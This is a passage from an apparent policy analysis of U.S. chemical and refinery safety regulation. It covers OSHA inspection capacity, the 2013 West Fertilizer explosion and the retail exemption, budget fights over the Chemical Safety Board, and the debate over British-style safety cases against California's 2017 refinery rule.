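Marshall defended lists of questions by arguing that they do find hazards. Inspectors using them also issued many "off-script" citations for problems the questions did not mention, so a list does not necessarily limit what an inspector looks for. But federal inspectors had done so few of the program quality verification inspections the CSB had recommended that OSHA had almost no evidence on whether short inspections find as much.

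The board's summary of its decision also omits the number of planned inspections OSHA was doing each year by 2019. One of the board's most serious criticisms in 2007 was the inspection rate of one site in 500, and a 2019 rate would have shown whether the extra training had led to more inspections.

### What the training figures leave out

The 411 federal staff include both inspectors and people who advise employers on compliance. They had taken an average of 2.0 PSM courses each, and the state staff had taken an average of 1.6.

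OSHA's 2017 directive requires more than this of the people in charge. A team leader must have completed three PSM courses and taken part in six PSM inspections. Someone who assesses a company's whole program must have completed two courses and taken part in three inspections. As in 2007, less experienced staff can assess only certain subjects.

The average federal trainee had therefore taken enough courses to assess a whole program but not to lead a team, and the average state trainee had not taken enough for either. The trainees may have included a core of highly experienced people, and many had gained experience in the refinery and chemical plant programs. But the figures OSHA gave the CSB are consistent with either 30 qualified team leaders or 150.

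### How many inspectors the work would take

Inspecting the 61 refineries in the federal program took about 1,000 hours each, or about 61,000 hours in total. That is about 30 inspector-years if one person works 2,000 hours a year. Inspecting all of them every three years would take about ten full-time inspectors, and every five years about six. Even if inspections of contractors doubled the hours, the team would be fairly small, so a federal agency could inspect every refinery thoroughly if refineries were all it had to inspect.

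The chemical sites make the job so large. At the refinery rate, inspecting the 2,816 facilities in the CSB's count would take about 2.8 million hours. Inspecting them all every five years would take about 280 inspectors working on nothing else, with no allowance for leave, training or time spent defending citations in court. State agencies would do part of this work, and most of the sites are simpler than a refinery. If the average inspection took 200 hours, about 56 inspectors could complete the cycle. However, the CSB's count included only facilities in the targeted industries. The CSB estimated in 2007 that EPA's similar program covered 15,000 sites, and it still covers close to 12,000.

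The best argument for the gap analysis is that OSHA, with a fixed number of specialists, can look briefly at many sites or closely at a few, and inspections do little to deter sites that never expect one. But the small number of refineries weakens the case for treating them like ammonia refrigeration plants. With perhaps ten or twenty additional specialists, OSHA could keep the long inspections for refineries and the most complex chemical plants and use short ones elsewhere.

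### Contra Costa County and Britain

Contra Costa County, an oil refining area near San Francisco, inspects hazardous sites under its own industrial safety ordinance and pays for the work with fees from those sites. When the CSB looked at the program in 2007, the county had five engineers who averaged 16 inspections a year and visited each covered site once every three years.

Those figures work out to about 48 sites, or roughly ten for each engineer. Engineers who did nothing but inspections could spend about 625 hours on each site, not far below OSHA's 1,000 hours for a refinery. The county was therefore doing something close to what the CSB wanted from OSHA. Matching the county's staffing across the 2,816 targeted facilities nationwide would have required about 290 engineers.

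Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, had 105 inspectors for high-hazard sites in 2007 and inspected each site every five years. Britain's oil and chemical industry was much smaller than America's.

Fees make this level of inspection easier to sustain. The county can charge a refinery for the hundreds of hours its inspection takes, so the program doesn't have to compete with schools or roads for money. Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the companies it regulates, which is the main weakness of auditors whom companies choose and pay. But a refinery has to pay the fee and can't hire a different inspector if it dislikes the findings.

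Frequent inspections by engineers do not guarantee safety. Contra Costa County's inspection program did not prevent the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. An inspector could have found the specialists' warnings in the company's files, but only by asking for the right documents, and would then have had to persuade managers to act.

### Recruiting inspectors and keeping them

OSHA's experience rules make its specialists slow to replace. An inspector who takes part in two PSM inspections a year needs three years to qualify as a team leader, and inspectors can qualify only if the agency keeps doing PSM inspections.

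OSHA can no longer get refinery team leaders as quickly by hiring from industry. In 2007, it accepted experience in chemical industry safety as one way to qualify to lead a refinery team. The 2017 requirements, as the Chemical Safety Board describes them, count only OSHA courses and earlier PSM inspections, so a process engineer with twenty years in refineries would still have to join six inspections before leading one. This is partly reasonable, because an engineer who knows how a relief system works may not know how to prove a violation to a judge. But the rule does not ensure that anyone on the team is an engineer, a gap that had already mattered at Anacortes.

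Pay makes the problem worse because refineries and consulting firms need many of the same skills and can usually pay more than a government agency, so they can hire inspectors whom OSHA has just trained. A regulator funded by fees can raise salaries more easily because it can pass the cost on to the companies it regulates.

OSHA lost more than 180 inspectors between September 2024 and September 2025, and its head, David Keeling, told a group of senators that he aimed to fill 180 vacant inspector positions, according to *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*, a summary of the exchange by the law firm Jones Walker. These figures cover inspectors of every kind, so they don't show how much harder it is to replace a process safety team leader. Hiring 180 recruits would not restore that experience for several years.

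### OSHA in 2026

OSHA had fewer inspectors in 2026 than at any time in the 35 years that the AFL-CIO, the main U.S. union federation, has published its annual safety report. Common Dreams reported that over that period the number of inspectors fell by 16 percent while the number of workplaces OSHA covers rose by 85 percent. The number of inspectors per workplace therefore fell by about 55 percent.

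OSHA also did 20 percent fewer inspections from April to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and found 42 percent fewer willful violations, according to agency statistics that the senators cited. The drop in willful violations is probably because OSHA looked less closely or changed how it classified violations, rather than because employers behaved better, since such a large and sudden improvement would be surprising.

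OSHA's budget was $632.3 million in 2025, and the Trump administration proposed cutting it by about 8 percent, to $582.4 million, for 2026 (Truthout, *Report Finds Workers Are Less Safe After Trump's First Year in Office*). In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill for 2027 that would cut funding for worker protection agencies (Poydock 2026, *Republican budget worsens underfunding of worker protection agencies*).

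OSHA's records of its own work are also unreliable. In September 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general warned that OSHA might have carried out nearly 500 inspections of small, low-risk employers that Congress had barred it from inspecting. OSHA checked 27 of the files and concluded that four inspections met none of the legal exceptions, while officials attributed the other 23 to coding errors, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). These files did not involve refineries, but OSHA uses its database of past citations to choose sites for PSM inspections. If similar errors are common in that database, the agency may send its few specialists to the wrong places.

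### The attempts to close the CSB

The Trump administration has also tried to abolish the CSB, which exposed these weaknesses. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request was its sixth attempt since 2017, according to Safety+Health. The White House argues that the CSB duplicates work by EPA and OSHA, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026). Barab, OSHA's former deputy head, replied that those agencies mainly look for violations, while the CSB can examine causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue and poor maintenance planning.

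The agencies' investigations overlap, since after a major accident they may all interview the same workers and examine the same equipment. But OSHA had little reason to publish a finding that it had neglected refineries, and it did not supply the information the CSB requested on the subject. Closing the CSB would also save little, because it has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million, roughly 2 percent of OSHA's.

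Congress has refused every request to close the CSB. For fiscal 2026, the House first proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million. The final bill gave the CSB $14 million and passed 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*.

A House subcommittee again proposed $8.2 million for the Chemical Safety Board for 2027. The full committee approved $14 million about a week after the Longview tank rupture of May 26, 2026, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The timing suggests that the rupture helped save the board's budget, although Congress had also rejected deep cuts the year before.

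Even with $14 million, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has limited capacity to investigate accidents. A major accident can occupy about 20 investigators, and the CSB had eight other investigations open when it began work at Longview, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. Its budget had been flat since 2023, and only two of its five board seats were filled. Catherine Sandoval, a former board member, said that companies report about eight chemical incidents a month and that the board can investigate only a small share of them.

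President Trump signed a temporary funding law on September 2 that runs until December 11, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* reports that the versions the House and Senate had passed kept most agencies in the CSB's spending bill at 2026 levels. The board's funding has therefore presumably continued at about $14 million a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the CSB's spending bill on November 12, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final amount while the Longview investigation continued.

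## West Fertilizer: hazardous sites the rules did not reach

More inspectors would not help at a site the process safety rules do not cover. On April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a dealer in West, Texas, that stored and blended fertilizer for farmers. About 20 minutes after the first report of the fire, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. OSHA's PSM standard did not apply to the site, and EPA's RMP rule did not cover the ammonium nitrate.

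### The explosion and the fire

The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). It damaged more than 150 off-site buildings, including a 145-bed nursing home, an apartment complex and three schools. The schools were empty because the explosion happened at 7:51 in the evening. Insurance-related losses came to about $230 million, but the company had only $1 million of coverage.

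Ammonium nitrate is a solid that supplies oxygen to a fire. Heat and contamination with fuel can make it explode. West Fertilizer kept it in plywood bins in a wood-framed building with no sprinklers or fire detection. The CSB concluded that soot, molten roofing asphalt and melted plastic from a conveyor had probably mixed with the hot surface of the pile.

The cause of the fire itself is less certain. In January 2016 the CSB reported that law enforcement was still considering faulty wiring, a short circuit in a golf cart, and arson. That May, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) ruled that someone had set the fire deliberately. It said it had "hypothesized, tested, and eliminated" all viable accidental and natural causes, according to Agri-Pulse's *Fire that led to West Fertilizer explosion was set on purpose* (2016). Chemistry World's *Fire that caused West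 Fertilizer explosion was a ‘criminal act’* reported that ATF named no suspect and offered a reward of up to $50,000. A conclusion reached by elimination depends on whether investigators considered every alternative and tested each one properly.

ATF mostly investigated how the fire started, while the CSB focused on why a building fire became an explosion. According to Safety News Alert, the CSB said in its preliminary report that combustible material stored near the fertilizer contributed to the explosion, regardless of how the fire began. Even a deliberately set fire would have been much less likely to set off the fertilizer in a concrete building with sprinklers.

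### OSHA's two rules

OSHA left ammonium nitrate off the PSM standard's list of chemicals, apparently by mistake. It had chosen reactive chemicals with the two highest danger ratings in a fire safety code, and ammonium nitrate had the second-highest. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s but dropped the idea because of "resource constraints and other priorities", according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

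The company also stored 34,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that dealers keep as a liquid under pressure. The PSM standard has a threshold of 10,000 pounds for ammonia, but it exempts retail facilities. OSHA treated a site as retail if more than half of its income came from direct sales to end users. West Fertilizer sold mainly to farmers, so it was exempt.

OSHA's 1971 standard on explosives and blasting agents did cover the ammonium nitrate. One section applies to sites that store more than 1,000 pounds, and West Fertilizer had between 80,000 and 120,000. But the industry seems to have been largely unaware of this. The standard's title suggests that it concerns only explosives, and in 1997 a lawyer for The Fertilizer Institute, a trade association, told EPA that it did not apply to sites without explosives. The CSB found no citations of any site under this section from 1999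 until the explosion. OSHA had last inspected the West site in 1985, when it cited the company over ammonia, respiratory protection and recordkeeping.

After the explosion, OSHA cited nine serious violations of this section, including poor ventilation and untreated wooden bins. Even full compliance might not have prevented the disaster, because the standard allows treated wooden bins, which still burn, and requires sprinklers only for more than 2,500 tons of bagged ammonium nitrate. DTN's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016) reported that the CSB concluded that following the standard would not be enough. But the board also found no evidence that ammonium nitrate had ever detonated at a U.S. site that complied with it.

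### EPA and Homeland Security

EPA's RMP rule covered the company's ammonia. When EPA drew up its own list in the early 1990s, it considered oxidizers such as ammonium nitrate but decided it lacked a sound technical basis for estimating how their explosions would affect people off the site.

In 2006 EPA cited West Fertilizer for failing to refile its risk management plan after it changed owners. The company then hired an insurer to develop a full plan for the ammonia, with emergency procedures and a maintenance program. West Fertilizer's 2011 plan named toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards, but not fire or explosion.

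The CSB took the company's response to EPA as evidence that the owners fixed problems when regulators pointed them out. The owners responded less to their insurer, which declined to renew the company's property policy in 2010 because the company had repeatedly ignored safety recommendations, such as replacing corroded wiring. Regulators' warnings may have worked better because regulators could enforce them by law.

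The Department of Homeland Security ran a separate program to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and attack. Companies had to report stocks above certain amounts, and the CSB put the threshold for West Fertilizer at 2,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate. The company had up to 60 times that amount but never filed a report, so the department did not know about its stock. Because the program relied on companies to identify themselves, a company that did not know about the requirement to report, or ignored it, would not appear in the records.

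### How a list with thresholds creates gaps

A list of chemicals with threshold quantities makes it fairly easy to tell whether a rule applies. An owner can check the inventory, and an inspector can prove coverage from delivery records. But such a list can also exempt some sites that are as dangerous as the ones it covers.

If a distributor that stores ammonia does not qualify for the retail exemption, the PSM threshold of 10,000 pounds applies to each of its processes. OSHA treats two tanks as a single process if they are connected or close enough that one release could involve both.

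| What the site stores | Listed chemical in one process | Does the PSM standard apply? |
|---|---|---|
| One tank with 9,900 pounds of ammonia | 9,900 pounds | No |
| One tank with 10,100 pounds of ammonia | 10,100 pounds | Yes |
| Two connected tanks with 9,900 pounds each | 19,800 pounds | Yes |
| Two tanks with 9,900 pounds each, too far apart for one release to involve both | 9,900 pounds in each process | No |
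| One tank with 9,900 pounds of ammonia beside 50 tons of ammonium nitrate | 9,900 pounds | No |

A site with 10,100 pounds of ammonia must follow all 14 elements, while one with 9,900 pounds must follow none, though a leak at either would endanger about the same number of people. The site with ammonium nitrate is probably the most dangerous of the five, but the standard does not count ammonium nitrate.

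A company can also stay exempt by keeping less ammonia on site. This improves safety, though it may mean more frequent deliveries.

Thresholds like these also don't depend on how close people live. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that 83 percent of the 40 Texas sites that stored fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate were within a quarter mile of a home. In Western Australia, by contrast, a site with more than 10 metric tons should be at least 240 meters from homes, and the government can limit how much a closer site stores. The apartment complex in West was about 140 meters from the fertilizer site.

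Reactive chemicals are especially hard to list because the danger often depends on what they touch. In 2002 the CSB identified 167 past accidents involving such chemicals and recommended that OSHA and EPA cover reactive hazards, including dangerous combinations. As of 2016, the board still rated both agencies' responses "unacceptable".

Under the Clean Air Act, owners have a general duty to prevent releases of any "extremely hazardous" substance, even one EPA has not listed. The CSB thought EPA could probably have cited West Fertilizer under this duty, but EPA did not. The duty gives inspectors and prosecutors broader grounds to act, but it does not identify which of a small dealer's products are extremely hazardous. Lawmakers face a similar choice between clear thresholds and broad duties in other fields, including AI, where some laws use revenue and computing power to decide which developers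 to cover.

### Executive Order 13650

President Obama responded to the explosion with Executive Order 13650, signed on August 1, 2013. The order set up a working group led by the heads of Homeland Security, EPA and the Labor Department. The group's tasks included sharing information, coordinating with state and local officials, and modernizing the rules. It published advice on storing ammonium nitrate in August 2013, and in June 2014 it sent the president a report with its findings and an action plan.

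West Fertilizer shows why the agencies needed to share data. The company had listed its ammonium nitrate in a 2012 inventory report, the kind companies file with state and local emergency planners. Homeland Security could have found the company by comparing those reports with its own records.

Such comparisons are difficult because each program had its own list of chemicals and its own thresholds. The emergency inventory covered ammonium nitrate at 10,000 pounds or more, Homeland Security covered some forms at 400 pounds or more, and EPA's RMP records did not include it. OSHA had no register of PSM sites to compare. A site missing from one database might be breaking the law or might be below that program's threshold. Comparing records would still have given officials a list of companies to call.

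The order also directed OSHA to "identify issues related to modernizing the PSM standard", according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*. In December 2013 OSHA asked the public for information on 17 possible changes to its rules. The CSB urged OSHA to reconsider the retail exemption.

### The retail exemption in court

OSHA's 1992 PSM standard exempted retailers, such as gasoline stations, which OSHA said generally sell chemicals in small packages and containers. Later OSHA letters and a directive introduced the 50 percent income test, which also exempted dealers that sold ammonia in bulk to commercial farms. In July 2015 OSHA withdrew the test by memorandum and limited the exemption to businesses that the Commerce Department classifies as retail trade. Bulk fertilizer dealers generally did not qualify.

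The Agricultural Retailers Association and The Fertilizer Institute sued, arguing that OSHA had changed the standard itself and so needed to go through formal rulemaking (Dabbs, *Agriculture Industry Pushes to Vacate PSM Retail Revision*, 2016). In May 2016 the government told the court that OSHA was considering writing its new reading into the standard (Department of Labor, *28(j) Letter*, 2016). The court ruled for the industry groups that September, holding that OSHA issues a standard when it acts to correct a particular hazard rather than just to adjust how it detects or enforces violations (Justia, *Agricultural Retailers Assoc. v. Dept. of Labor*, 2016).

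The result was lopsided. OSHA had widened the exemption through letters and a directive, but it needed a full rulemaking to narrow it again.

Narrowing the exemption would have brought West Fertilizer's ammonia under the PSM standard, but not its ammonium nitrate. The CSB argued that this might still have helped, because the company would have had to study what stood near its ammonia tanks and might have learned that the contents of the fertilizer building could explode. That is possible, but the company had already reviewed the hazards of the same tanks for EPA without listing fire or explosion. Adding ammonium nitrate to the standard's list would have addressed the danger much more directly.

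### The stalled revision

Nearly 13 years after asking for information on revising its Process Safety Management (PSM) standard, OSHA has not proposed a rule. It finished its small business review in August 2016 and held a public meeting in October 2022, according to SAFTENG's *OSHA’s progress in revising the PSM Standard*. In September 2025 it moved the revision to its "long-term actions", as J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reported. According to the law firm Orr & Reno, this category means that OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action on the revision within 12 months. The revision was still there in the agenda that the White House released on July 3, 2026.

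EPA moved faster, adopting its short-lived rule on outside audits in 2017.

The delay also holds up the only recommendation still open from the CSB's Texas City investigation, that OSHA require safety reviews of organizational changes such as staff cuts. Congress has set no deadline for the revision, though it set one for the original standard.

### The case for narrow coverage

The retail exemption rested on the reasonable assumption that retailers would hold only small amounts of dangerous chemicals and were unlikely to have a major release, as the University of Maryland explains. A small fertilizer dealer might have to hire consultants to write the kind of 14-element program that a refinery's own engineers can run. In October 2015, a bipartisan group of lawmakers warned the Labor Secretary that OSHA's change to the exemption would be costly for small and medium-sized businesses. The Agricultural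 Retailers Association cited "significant economic costs and absence of any safety benefit", according to Safety+Health's *Retail exemption for PSM standard must undergo rulemaking process, appeals court rules*.

The claim of no safety benefit is overstated, because the explosion damaged West Fertilizer's ammonia tanks, and a stronger blast could have released the gas into the town. But the retailers could fairly point out that ammonia had not caused the disaster OSHA was responding to.

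Wider coverage would also leave OSHA's inspectors less time for each site. The fertilizer industry estimated that the 2015 change would bring in more than 3,800 sites, and the law firm Haynes Boone put the number at up to 4,800. At OSHA's average of 25 hours per inspection, one visit to each of 3,800 sites would take 95,000 hours, more than the whole refinery program took. If OSHA left most of the new sites uninspected, it would be relying on firms with little expertise to write good safety plans and follow them unchecked.

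EPA (2026) makes a related argument in its proposal to cut back the RMP rule. EPA aims to remove burdens where no specific data show that a requirement reduces accidental releases. Rules against rare disasters can seldom pass this test, so applying it strictly would favor narrow coverage even where the danger is obvious.

The objections about cost and staffing are strongest against applying the whole PSM standard to small dealers. The CSB also offered OSHA the simpler option of updating the explosives standard. New sites would have to use noncombustible bins, and existing sites would get perhaps three to five years to replace wooden ones. Sites would also need sprinklers, fire detection and separate storage for combustible materials. Fertilizer stores are much more alike than refineries, which weakens the case for a management-based rule. A dealer can replace a wooden bin without writing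 a hazard analysis, and an inspector can check the bin in minutes.

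## Comparing regimes: the safety case and California's revised refinery rule

Simple hardware rules may suit fertilizer stores, but refineries vary too much for them. After the Anacortes and Richmond accidents, CSB staff proposed requiring refinery companies to persuade a regulator, through a written argument known as a safety case, that their plants were safe enough to run. Britain and several other countries regulate some hazardous industries in roughly this way.

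### What the CSB thought was missing

The PSM standard requires a company to analyze its hazards but does not say how far it must reduce them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) calls such rules "activity-based" because a company can comply by completing a task. It finds that only two of the standard's 14 elements, hazard analysis and mechanical integrity, contain anything like a goal.

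Chevron's 2009 hazard analysis did not name corrosion as a possible cause of a leak in the piping. It listed suitable metals and effective inspections as safeguards without checking whether they worked. In 2006, a management of change review had considered a proposal to upgrade the piping to a more corrosion-resistant steel, but it limited the work to a small section and left the part that later ruptured in service. After the fire, California issued only one citation about Chevron's hazard analysis, which concerned hazards from neighboring units. It did not cite the company for limiting the upgrade.

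Calling the standard "activity-based" is a slight exaggeration, because it requires companies to resolve their hazard analysis teams' recommendations and correct deficient equipment. But Chevron's corrosion specialists took no part in the 2009 analysis, so their warnings did not become team recommendations.

The CSB also objected that companies did not have to send their hazard analyses to the regulator, and that the regulator had no duty to judge the quality of those analyses. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014), chairman Rafael Moure-Eraso said companies had "a default right to operate" until an accident or other bad news drew attention to them.

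### How a safety case works

Britain adopted its offshore safety regime after the 1988 explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Government inspectors had visited the platform weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" (Steinzor, 2011, *Lessons from the North Sea*). The government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and required a safety case for every installation.

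The process has five main steps, which a corroding pipe like Chevron's can illustrate:

1. The operator writes the case, which typically runs to several hundred pages. It would name corrosion as a hazard, describe the safeguards and give evidence that they work.
2. The operator submits the case, and the regulator's specialists review it. A metallurgist might ask for measurements of the pipe's thickness.
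3. The regulator decides whether to accept the case. Offshore, an installation cannot operate without an accepted case. Onshore, the regulator gives the operator its conclusions and can stop operations if the precautions are seriously deficient.
4. Inspectors compare the site with the case. If the operator promised yearly thickness checks, they can ask for the results.
5. The operator updates the case at least every five years, and sooner if it makes a major change.

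The operator must show that it has reduced risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British law, this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The offshore guidance that Steinzor describes capped each worker's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 per year and valued preventing a death at £6 million.

Suppose a better pipe would cut the yearly chance of a fire that kills five people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over 20 years, the expected number of deaths it prevents is:

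5 × (0.001 − 0.0001) × 20 = 0.09

At £6 million per death, the company would have to install the pipe if the extra cost was below £540,000. But if its engineers had estimated both risks at a tenth of those levels, the limit would be £54,000. The decision can therefore depend on an estimate that outsiders would find very hard to check.

British regulators have since relied less on these calculations and more on whether a company follows good industry practice. This makes ALARP easier to apply, but it would not have solved the problem at Anacortes, where the industry's guidance was wrong.

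A safety case regime also shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. At Toledo, OSHA lost most of its relief valve citations because it could not prove that BP's engineering fell short of the required practice. Under a safety case regime, BP would have had to show the regulator that its limits were safe.

Regulators sometimes accept a safety case before the operator has finished its safety improvements. British offshore operators needed accepted cases by the end of November 1995, and many could not complete their improvements in time. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE accepted many of those cases on the basis of continuing improvement programs. Inspectors then had to make sure that the operators carried out those programs.

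### The split within the board

In December 2013, CSB staff published a draft urging California to replace its "patchwork" of rules with a regime like Britain's, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* (2013). The three board members considered the draft at a five-hour public meeting in Richmond the next month. Moure-Eraso voted to adopt it, but Mark Griffon and Beth Rosenberg voted to wait 120 days.

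Griffon wanted practical questions answered, such as whether California's regulator had the authority to make refineries correct hazards promptly. Rosenberg said she was "90 percent sure" she wanted to change the national regime, but wanted to do so "from a position of strength" (KQED's *US Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014)). The dispute was therefore more about whether the proposal was ready than about the principle.

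Staff and board members then traveled to Britain to study its system, and the board approved a final report unanimously in November 2014. Safety+Health's *CSB recommends stricter regulations for California refineries* reported that the board had reaffirmed its support for the safety case. But the final recommendation to California, which the CSB later reprinted in full, never uses the term. It asks the state to add several features of a safety case regime to its existing rule:

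- a goal of reducing risk to ALARP "or similar"
- written reasons for believing that safeguards will be effective
- a thorough review of each hazard analysis by technically competent regulators
- elected worker safety representatives, and authority for workers to stop unsafe work
- a public summary of each hazard analysis

The board's recommendation no longer includes a requirement that a refinery have the regulator's acceptance to operate, the feature that most clearly separates a safety case regime from the PSM standard.

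### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod review

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) identifies confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached, as one of her main concerns. Engineers who have to show that a pipe is safe may collect its good inspection results. They would be more likely to look for places nobody has measured if they had to find out how the pipe could fail. A regulator who reads only their safety case may come to share its assumptions.

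The standard example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and had become a paperwork exercise. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the same failure as a "paperwork culture", in which people spend their time arguing that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

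Other specialists disagree about how serious the bias is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the risk credible but reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that companies write safety cases only after designing a system.

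The Nimrod review is strong evidence that a safety case can be worthless, but weaker evidence against the British oil and chemical regime, because the Ministry of Defence both operated the aircraft and oversaw its safety. The PSM standard does not prevent the same bias. Tesoro's hazard analysis teams at Anacortes worked from untested assumptions, and no outside specialist had to approve the result. A skilled and skeptical reviewer might have challenged those assumptions, so the value of outside review depends heavily on whether the regulator can hire such people.

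### Staffing, secrecy and tolerated risk

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, law professor Rena Steinzor argued that even a minimally effective safety case regime for offshore drilling would need vastly more staff, which Congress was unlikely to fund. The responsible U.S. agency then had 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or about 60 facilities per inspector.

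The numbers are more manageable for refineries, since the United States had only about 150 of them. But California would still have needed specialists who could challenge Chevron's experts. The CSB found that the state's regulators had too few technical staff, and that those staff earned much less than the refinery employees they dealt with.

Steinzor also objected to the secrecy of safety cases. In Britain, only the company, its consultants, the regulator and, in some circumstances, a worker representative could see a complete offshore safety case. Neighbors, journalists and independent engineers could not check whether the regulator had accepted a poor argument. The secrecy is a serious flaw, but a country that adopts safety cases could publish at least part of them.

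Steinzor's third objection was that Britain tolerated too much risk. If all 200 workers on a platform faced the maximum permitted risk of death, 1 in 1,000 a year, one would die every five years on average. But operators must reduce risks below that limit where practicable. Steinzor also writes in her summary that operators need spend no more than $1.5 million per life saved, but this leaves out the sixfold multiplier she describes later, which raises the figure to about $9.5 million.

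Steinzor preferred to require the best available safety equipment, publish compliance documents and impose strong civil and criminal liability.

### The industry's case for the existing rule

Ron Chittim of the American Petroleum Institute told the CSB that a safety case regime "would add complexity and uncertainty" without guaranteed benefits. Catherine Reheis-Boyd, president of the Western States Petroleum Association (WSPA), warned against disrupting programs with "a long record of acceptance and success".

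Companies and inspectors had spent two decades learning the PSM standard, and a new regime would have taken many of them away from other safety work for years. Britain's early offshore safety cases had similar problems, including excessive complexity and too little involvement of workers, according to Risktec's *Deepwater aftermath*. The industry's claim of success is harder to accept after the accidents at Texas City, Anacortes and Richmond, where the existing system failed, but those accidents don't show that a safety case regime would have done better.

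### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

The best evidence for safety case regimes comes from the North Sea. Oil and gas leaks fell offshore in both Britain and Norway under these regimes, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Leaks are a better measure than deaths because they are more frequent. But Britain also replaced its offshore regulator after Piper Alpha, and companies had strong reasons to improve their platforms anyway. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the decline came from safety cases. Norway's regime also differs from Britain's, and Norway does not call it a safety case regime.

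Evidence on refineries is weaker. The CSB cited the insurer Swiss Re's finding that financial losses from refinery accidents were three times as high in the United States as in an "EU cluster" of countries. Despite its name, the cluster included all of Europe, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Saudi Arabia, the Gulf States and Egypt, which do not share one regulatory system. Financial losses also depend on a refinery's size, age and value, and a fire may cause large losses without injuring anyone.

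However, Steinzor cited a 2005 self-audit by HSE that she thought showed profound gaps in the British system, and a British study that suggested alarming neglect of safety equipment in the North Sea. An accepted safety case evidently did not guarantee that operators maintained the safeguards it described.

She also asked why BP, with its long experience of British safety cases, had done so badly in the United States. BP's American record is weak evidence about safety cases, since the regime did not apply to its American sites. If BP had a better record in Britain, that would be evidence for safety cases. A useful study would compare similar refineries under the two systems, using the same definition of an accident.

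Supporters of safety cases would have had to justify them to the U.S. government, which expects agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued that offshore safety cases could pass this test. Habli and colleagues note that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth the cost. That is also true of much of the PSM standard, so the lack of proof is not a reason to prefer it to safety cases.

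### What California adopted in 2017

California did not adopt a safety case regime. In May 2017 its Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board approved a longer PSM rule for refineries, section 5189.1, which took effect that October. The state's director of industrial relations called it "the most protective regulation in the nation", according to Insurance Journal (2017). Its main additions respond closely to past accidents:

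- **Hierarchy of controls:** Companies must consider the most effective safeguards first. For a corroding pipe, a steel that resists corrosion ranks above a leak detector, and both rank above a procedure for inspecting the pipe.
- **Damage mechanism reviews:** Specialists must study how equipment could corrode, crack or otherwise deteriorate.
- **Safeguard analysis:** Companies must assess whether their safeguards work instead of only listing them.
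- **Organizational change:** Companies must review how changes in personnel could affect safety. The federal standard still lacks this requirement.
- **Worker participation:** Workers and their representatives take part in safety reviews, and workers can stop work they consider unsafe.

The rule also requires companies to study staffing levels and fatigue, investigate the root causes of serious incidents and assess their safety culture.

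California's revised rule leaves out the regulator's review. Refineries have to submit their hazard analyses only if the state asks for them, and the state does not have to audit or inspect refineries. The CSB nonetheless closed its recommendation in July 2021 as an "acceptable alternative action". It reasoned that the state could already request the analyses and inspect when it wished, and that companies had to audit themselves every three years.

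That reasoning is weak on this point because in 2014 the board criticized a system that did not require anyone outside the company to judge the quality of its hazard analysis, and California kept that system. Inspectors now have better requirements to enforce, but they still have to find the faults in a company's analysis.

### Enforcement since 2017

Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, issued 167 citations under the rule between 2018 and April 17, 2026. Penalties totaled about $759,000, or about $4,500 per citation, although some of the amounts may already reflect settlements. These totals are sums of the yearly figures in *29 CFR 5189.1* (2026), a page on a private website that compiles Labor Department data and wrongly gives the rule a federal number.

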